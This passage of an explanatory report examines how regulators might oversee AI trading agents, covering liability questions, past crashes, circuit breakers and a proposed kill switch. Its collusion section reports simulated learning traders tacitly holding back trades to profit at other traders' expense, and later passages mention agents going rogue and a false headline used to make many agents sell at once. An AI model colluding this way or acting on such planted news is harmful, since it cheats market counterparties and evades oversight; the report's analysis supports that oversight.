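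Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient. In her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), a letter of 1 April, Breeden had rejected the charge by Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach.

In the United States, the argument has centred on retail accounts. On 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democratic members of the House of Representatives, sent 13 questions to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, in a letter that five colleagues also signed. They wrote that the brokers' disclaimers "create uncertainty regarding legal responsibility among brokers, AI developers and retail investors". They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces any of the broker's duties, when an agent or its developer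 must register as a broker or adviser, and what liability the developer bears. They also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended safeguards such as position limits, trade approval, transaction logs and a process for customer disputes.

Finally, they asked whether the SEC's existing powers are sufficient or Congress needs to act. They urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal, withdrawn in 2025, on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology.

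Foster and Sherman asked the SEC for answers by 31 July. A blog post, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026), found no public reply by 13 August. The SEC may have answered privately or later, and the lack of a public reply does not establish its view.

Michael Selig chairs the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. At a forum on 28 October, he asked how the rules apply to software that trades crypto for its users and who is accountable for what it does, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). His example was a refrigerator that stakes Ether, committing some of that cryptocurrency to help run the network and earning a return. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that he promised a "grounded" approach that is also mindful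 of the risks, and that he asked the industry for its views.

A refrigerator that trades futures can't register with the CFTC or pay damages, so any duty has to fall on its owner, its manufacturer or the developer of its software. American law generally requires anyone paid to advise others on futures trading to register. It is harder to say whether this requirement should cover a company that sells a general-purpose model, which one customer uses to trade futures and another to plan meals.

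Another idea is a "know your agent" check, modelled on the know-your-customer rules that require financial firms to verify their customers' identities. A broker would record which agent is connected, who developed it, which version is running and on whose authority it acts. Identifying an agent would not make its trades safe, but the record would help investigators after an accident and let the broker block a version with a known fault.

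### Existing rules or new ones

Atkins had already argued for relying on established principles before the House letter. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he placed AI in a line of tools running from the telegraph and the ticker tape to the electronic order book. He said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy", and that the SEC would not dictate which models they use because rules written around today's technology would become outdated. In March he had summarized this approach as "misconduct remains misconduct, regardless of the medium", according to Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Atkins On AI* (2026).

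There are good reasons to apply the same rules to trading systems whatever technology they use. Regulators fined Knight Capital and Citigroup without having to decide whether their systems were intelligent. A special rule for "AI trading" would have to define the term, and firms would have an incentive to design or describe their programs to fall just outside the definition. A limit on order size protects a customer equally well whether a person, a fixed rule or a language model chose the order.

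The case for new rules is strongest where the existing ones were written for a different arrangement of people. Under Atkins's principle, firms are responsible for the tools they deploy, but in a retail account it isn't obvious who has deployed the agent. The customer chose it, and she is not a regulated firm. Foster and Sherman argue that AI companies have so far operated largely outside securities regulation. Atkins acknowledged that opaque models make it harder to understand how decisions are reached and by whom.

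His own example of good regulation also leaves room for new rules. In the 1990s, the SEC first dealt with electronic trading systems through individual letters, then wrote a framework for them once the market had matured. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. Regulators who act early may write a rule that fits the first products badly, but customers bear the losses while regulators wait.

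Existing duties already identify who is responsible when a firm trades with its own program, so a new rule would add little, except perhaps for offences that require intent. Retail agents need a more specific rule. It could be narrow, requiring the broker to enforce limits that the agent can't change, keep a record of the agent's orders and provide a way to dispute them, without making the broker judge every trade. Customers would probably pay some of the broker's costs of meeting these requirements.

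Private lawsuits are a poor substitute because the accounts are small. Robinhood's agentic accounts held less than $2,000 on average in autumn 2026. A customer who loses $500 to an agent's mistake could spend more than that on a lawyer before finding out whether to sue the broker or the developer.

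## Harm from many automated systems acting together

A market can fall sharply even when every program trades as its owner intended. Each program sells within its mandate and limits, but together the sales push the price much further than any owner expected. Pre-trade checks don't prevent this, because a firm's gateway can count only the firm's own orders.

### How one sale triggers the next

Suppose three firms each own 100,000 shares of a company, priced at $100 a share. Each firm has a program that sells all the firm's shares if the price falls to a set threshold. Selling 100,000 shares lowers the price by $2. Bad news then brings the price down to $97.

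| Thresholds | Who sells | Final price |
|---|---|---|
| $97, $94 and $91 | One firm | $95 |
| $97, $95.50 and $94 | All three, one after another | $91 |
| $97, $97 and $97 | All three at once | $91 |

If the thresholds are far apart, the first firm's sale lowers the price to $95 and the selling stops. If they are closer together, the drop to $95 triggers the second firm's sale, which lowers the price to $93 and triggers the third. Different thresholds therefore help only if the gap between them is larger than the price drop each sale causes. When the thresholds are the same, the result may be worse than the table shows, because buyers have no time to arrive between sales.

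A firm that tests its rule in isolation would expect to sell between $97 and $95, at an average of about $96. If all three firms sell together, the average is about $94, so each receives $200,000 less than it expected. A firm could hardly have foreseen this, because firms keep their thresholds secret to stop others from selling just ahead of them.

Some programs sell a little more after every small fall instead of waiting for a threshold. If each 1% fall leads to sales that lower the price by another *k* per cent, the total fall is

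1 + k + k² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k) per cent

provided *k* is below 1. One firm with a *k* of 0.3 turns a 1% fall into about 1.4%, which looks harmless. Three such firms have a combined *k* of 0.9 and turn it into 10%. With a fourth, *k* exceeds 1 and the formula has no end point, so the price keeps falling until new buyers appear or the programs have nothing left to sell.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

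On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. In January 1988 a presidential task force concluded, in what is usually called the Brady report, that *portfolio insurance* had played a large part in the fall. Many pension funds had adopted this strategy to limit their losses. They used a computer model to calculate how much to sell as the market fell and how much to buy back as it rose. The funds mostly sold index futures, which was cheaper and quicker than selling the shares.

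The strategy made sense for a single fund whose sales were too small to affect the market. But the Brady report estimated that such programs covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. Prices fell by about 10% in the three trading days before the crash. Under typical models, the funds would have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. That left at least $8 billion of sales overdue when trading opened on Monday, and Monday's fall added to the amount they needed to sell. Other traders could guess that these sales were coming, which gave them a reason to sell first.

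That Monday, portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, over 40% of the futures volume excluding floor traders who dealt for themselves. Three of the insurers also sold just under $2 billion of shares directly, out of $21 billion sold on the New York Stock Exchange. The selling spread between markets through *index arbitrage*, in which traders buy the cheaper of the futures and the shares and sell the other. As insurers pushed the futures down, arbitrageurs bought them and sold shares. When the stock exchange's systems fell behind, arbitrage largely broke down and the two prices drifted apart. The low futures price then frightened shareholders.

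Economists still dispute how much of the crash the programs caused. The Brady report's account begins with bad news about the trade deficit and a proposed tax on takeovers. Richard Roll, in *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988), compared 23 national markets and found that 19 fell by more than 20% that month. The American decline was the fifth smallest, although portfolio insurance was most common there. This is good evidence that the programs weren't necessary for a crash, but they may still have made the American fall faster, and the fall in New York may have frightened investors elsewhere. The backlog of sales is hard to dismiss as a cause of how fast prices fell on Monday.

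### The volume rule of 6 May 2010

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, which the SEC and the CFTC published in September 2010, gives the largest role in that day's events to a single execution program. An American mutual fund company wanted to hedge shares it owned by selling about $4.1 billion of S&P 500 futures (75,000 E-mini contracts). Investors were already nervous about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. the company started a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time.

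A volume rule normally slows a sale when few people are trading, but it works badly when the volume comes from traders passing the same contracts to each other. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts at first, then began to resell them. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the 9% rule, 27,000 contracts of volume call for sales of 2,430, about twelve times the firms' net purchases.

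The sale took about 20 minutes, or about 3,750 contracts a minute. An earlier sale of the same number of contracts, which used both manual trading and programs that factored in price and time, took more than five hours, or at most 250 contracts a minute. The futures fell by more than 5% in the four and a half minutes ending at 2:45:27.

One second later, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic safeguard paused the futures market for five seconds. The safeguard acts when the next trades would move the price too far at once. Selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. The price began to recover soon after trading resumed. The mutual fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then and sold the rest as prices rose. The short pause probably worked because programs can easily submit new orders within five seconds, even though a person hardly has time to reconsider.

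The fall in individual shares then got worse. Many firms' systems had paused automatically because prices were moving abruptly. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but together the pauses took buyers out of the market at the same time. Some sell orders met only placeholder bids, as low as one cent, that nobody had expected to fill. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their value moments earlier. A kill switch that protects one firm can therefore leave others with fewer people to trade with.

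The futures exchange's owner, CME Group, objected to the emphasis on one seller. The seller's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume, and it sold more than half of them after the price reached its low. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) studied records of individual trades and found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing the same futures market and said he had contributed to the imbalance on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

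The sale's share of daily volume, which CME cites, is a weak defence because the sale's effect depended on how much the market could absorb in the 13 minutes before the pause. But the official report doesn't show that the sale would have caused a crash on a calmer day. A price floor 2% below the starting price would have stopped the program well before the market reached its low, and would only have delayed the owner's sale.

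### Halts, price bands and cancelled trades

A *circuit breaker* is a halt or slowdown in trading that a trading venue or a whole market imposes, not one firm. The Brady report recommended coordinating circuit breakers across shares, futures and options, because a halt in one market can send sellers to another. American exchanges adopted their first market-wide halts in 1988. None was triggered on 6 May 2010, when the first threshold was a 10% fall. Regulators later lowered that threshold to 7%.

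| Measure | Trigger | Action | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | S&P 500 falls 7%, then 13%, from the previous close | Share trading stops for 15 minutes | People sell early to avoid being locked in |
| Market-wide closure | S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading ends for the day | Owners who need cash cannot sell |
| Price band | For most large companies, a price 5% from the recent average | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds | Funds that hold the share become hard to value |
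| Futures pause | The next trades would move the price too far | Matching stops for a few seconds | Related markets keep trading |
| Cancellation | A trade was far from a reference price | The exchange reverses it | Traders who have already hedged it are exposed |

The 15-minute halts do not apply near the end of the day, and the price bands are wider then.

A halt works by giving buyers time to arrive. In the example with three identical thresholds, stopping trade at $97 leaves orders to sell 300,000 shares waiting. If new buyers take 200,000 of those shares at $97 during the pause, the remaining 100,000 push the price down to only $95 instead of $91. If no buyers arrive, the halt only postpones the fall.

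Halts can also speed up the selling they are meant to stop. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall in its main share index, and a closure for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in about two minutes. Shareholders knew that if the index fell another two points, they could not sell until the next day. The authorities suspended the scheme that night, after four trading days. Investors had other reasons to sell, including a weaker currency, so the rush cannot be attributed entirely to the halt. In the United States, the second threshold is six points beyond the first. Share trading halted there four times in March 2020, but the market did not fall far enough to reach the second threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later found no significant sign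 of a rush to sell before those halts.

Price bands caused a different problem on 24 August 2015, when they triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 American shares and exchange-traded funds. A fund's price is tied to the value of the shares it holds. With many of those shares paused, traders couldn't be sure what the funds were worth, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

Cancelling trades can cause losses for people who bought during a crash. Suppose a share worth $40 drops to $12, and a trader buys 10,000 shares and immediately sells them on another exchange for $39. If the first exchange cancels the purchase but the sale stands, the trader is short 10,000 shares, and buying them back at $40 turns a $270,000 profit into a $10,000 loss. In May 2010 the exchanges chose the 60% cutoff only after the crash. A trader who doesn't know which trades will stand has good reason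 to stop buying when the market most needs buyers. Fixed cancellation rules, announced beforehand, remove some of that doubt.

### When learning systems rush for the exit

People wrote the selling rules used in 1987 and 2010, so an investigator could read them. A system that learns may come to behave the same way without anyone having written a rule for it. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a study for the European Central Bank, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) put automated investors into a simplified mutual fund. Each investor chose between keeping its shares and redeeming them for cash. As in a bank run, an investor could lose by staying if the others left.

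Some of the investors used *Q-learning*, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps an estimate of what each action is worth and updates it after each result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff − old estimate)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the estimate. All the Q-learning investors ended up redeeming, even when the economy was strong enough to make staying the better choice. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the *hot stove effect*, after the idea that someone who burns a hand once never touches a stove again, even a cold one.

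Suppose staying in a fund pays $2 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, while redeeming always pays $1. Staying is worth $1.80 on average. After one default, a program with the correct estimate and an α of 0.5 lowers its estimate to $0.90. It then redeems every time, so it never gets the results from staying that would correct the error. If every investor learns this way, they all leave a sound fund.

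The other investors were language models, and they never redeemed when the economy was strong. In the middle range, where economic theory allows either everyone to stay or everyone to leave, some stayed and others left. Identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do. Giving each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy brought their predictions closer together, and they then took the same action. The Q-learning investors did not respond to such information.

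In these results, sharing a model produced agreement at the extremes but did not guarantee it in the middle range. This only partly supports the common worry that firms using the same model will all make the same trade, but agreement does the most damage during a severe shock. Wang and Saxena's test also gives a reason to expect models from different suppliers to react alike to dramatic news, because models from three suppliers each sold everything after one fake headline.

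### Collusion that nobody arranged

Learning systems can also coordinate at other traders' expense. In the best-known finance study of this, by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, simulated traders had private information about an asset's value and learned by trial and error how much to trade. They came to react less to their information than competing traders would, and so earned more than competition should allow. They had no agreement, no way to communicate and no intent to collude.

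Traders can make more money by trading less. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $50 is worth $52, and that the price rises by $1 for every 100,000 shares they buy in total.

| | Each buys | Final price | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 66,667 shares | $51.33 | $44,444 |
| Holding back | 50,000 shares | $51.00 | $50,000 |

Both traders gain by buying less, while the people who sold to them get a worse price and the market price stays further from the true value. But each trader can earn more by cheating. If one buys 75,000 while the other buys 50,000, the one that cheats earns $56,250.

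*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on how markets work, describes two ways in which the simulated traders in that study kept profits high. One was the threat that if a trader cheated, the other would punish it by trading aggressively in later rounds. This arose only when prices were not too efficient and the informed traders' advantage was not too large. The other was a shared flaw in learning, which Dou, Goldstein and Ji call "artificial stupidity". A program that happens to lose money on an aggressive trade can learn to avoid such trades permanently, and if all the programs have this flaw, they all hold back. This second behavior persisted even in efficient markets. It would also be harder to prosecute, because there is no threat or agreement to find.

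Prices depend on shared errors even when nobody colludes. If 100 traders each misjudge a share's value by about $1 and their errors are independent, the error in their average is about 10 cents. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.5, it is

√(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ $0.71

and adding more traders barely helps. The survey warns that a market which works well with many naive traders may stop working well if they all run the same model.

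How far this applies to real markets depends largely on how stable market conditions are. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated two identical firms whose programs set prices for goods, not securities, and observed only prices and their own firm's profits. The programs could settle on high prices within 50,000 periods, and in 36% of simulations they had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. 50,000 periods would take 137 years at one decision a day but just over two trading days at one decision a second, so the time needed to learn is no obstacle for a trading program. But the simulated firms faced the same demand and the same single competitor throughout, whereas in a real market a third trader can enter, notice that the share is still $1 too cheap and buy it.

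The ECB's simulated fund is also much simpler than a real one, with no human investors and no manager who can suspend redemptions. These experiments show how certain learning methods can produce runs or collusion without being instructed to, but regulators can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

### Testing for herds before they form

The Bank of England is working on this with the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios alongside programs that follow fixed rules. Researchers will compare how the two kinds interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints, and look for conditions that make their decisions more alike. They will also study what happens under stress and which interventions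 change the agents' behaviour. When BIS launched the project in June 2026, its page gave no results. Breeden said the project could also explore whether an agent's objective could include public goals, for instance through a penalty for selling into a falling market. Such a penalty would cost the agent's owner money, so firms would be unlikely to adopt it unless their competitors had to.

Few firms yet give agents enough authority to make herding dangerous. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 80% of respondents used agents to support decisions under human control, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). The respondents came from across financial services, so the figures for trading may differ. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, cited another survey in a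 speech, in which 5% of asset managers said they gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades (The Brussels Times, *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*). St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders consider agentic trading a long way off, partly because an agent might go rogue.

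Surveys of regulated firms may miss agents that individuals build. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a hydrologist who had never traded describes using an AI coding tool to build a system that trades prediction markets unattended. The hydrologist argues that thousands of people are doing the same with a few similar models, outside the institutions that central banks watch. The concern about shared models is fair, but the sums are still small. Robinhood's agentic accounts held $250 million in October 2026, about 6% of the single sale that began at 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010. Sums this small could move a prediction market or a small company's shares much more easily than the S&P 500.

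### A market-wide stop for faulty AI trading

Breeden also asked whether the authorities need a way to slow or halt trading across the whole market when faulty AI models have set off a crash. She posed this as a question for research and did not propose a design. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

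The simplest version would halt all traders, as existing circuit breakers do. It would work without identifying which orders came from AI, and would work equally well against a fault in an ordinary program. But a fault in one widely used model would also stop pension funds and human traders. A selective stop would block only the faulty agents, but it would require three things that markets do not have in a usable form.

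**A way to identify the agents.** European firms must already be able to say which algorithm produced an order. But 50 firms could give 50 names to programs that all rely on the same language model. A venue would need every order labelled with the model and its version, information that a "know your agent" check might supply. Firms would have to report changes promptly, since a supplier can update a model overnight. Someone would also have to audit the labels, because an owner who wanted to avoid the stop could leave the label off.

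A fall in prices could trigger a block on trading agents, but although it is easy to measure, it does not reveal a fault. The trigger might instead require that agents using one model account for most of the net selling during a sharp fall. That could still happen after real bad news, when selling is reasonable and other traders are slower to react. A false alarm would be expensive because the agents may be buying as well. Suppose that in one minute the market receives $100 million of sell orders and $80 million of buy orders, and agents place $40 million of the sell orders and $50 million of the buy orders. Blocking the agents leaves $60 million of sell orders and $30 million of buy orders, so the shortfall in buy orders grows from $20 million to $30 million. Blocking only the agents' sell orders would avoid this, but it would stop owners who need to sell from doing so.

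The trigger would also be a target for attack. Anyone able to make many agents sell at once, perhaps with a false headline, could shut down competitors that use the same model.

An emergency stop needs someone with the authority to use it. An exchange can halt its own market and a broker can disconnect its own customers, but neither can stop the same model from trading elsewhere. A central bank can see more of the system but usually has no direct control over foreign exchanges, and none over a crypto exchange that runs on smart contracts. The company that supplies the model could cut it off everywhere at once. Lagarde described a similar case from June 2026, when an American export-control order covering two advanced models led their provider to suspend access, and European users abruptly lost it. A supplier that cut off access during a crash would also disconnect people who use the model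 for medicine or accounting, and would leave trading agents with open orders and half-finished hedges.

The authorities could start with a narrower arrangement. Market-wide halts would remain the emergency measure, and exchanges would coordinate them across shares and futures. At first, the authorities would use labels on orders only to investigate accidents and to measure how closely agents on the same model trade together. If regulators found from those measurements that a selective stop would remove more selling than buying, they could then agree on who may order one, how long it may last, and how owners would close the positions their agents left open.
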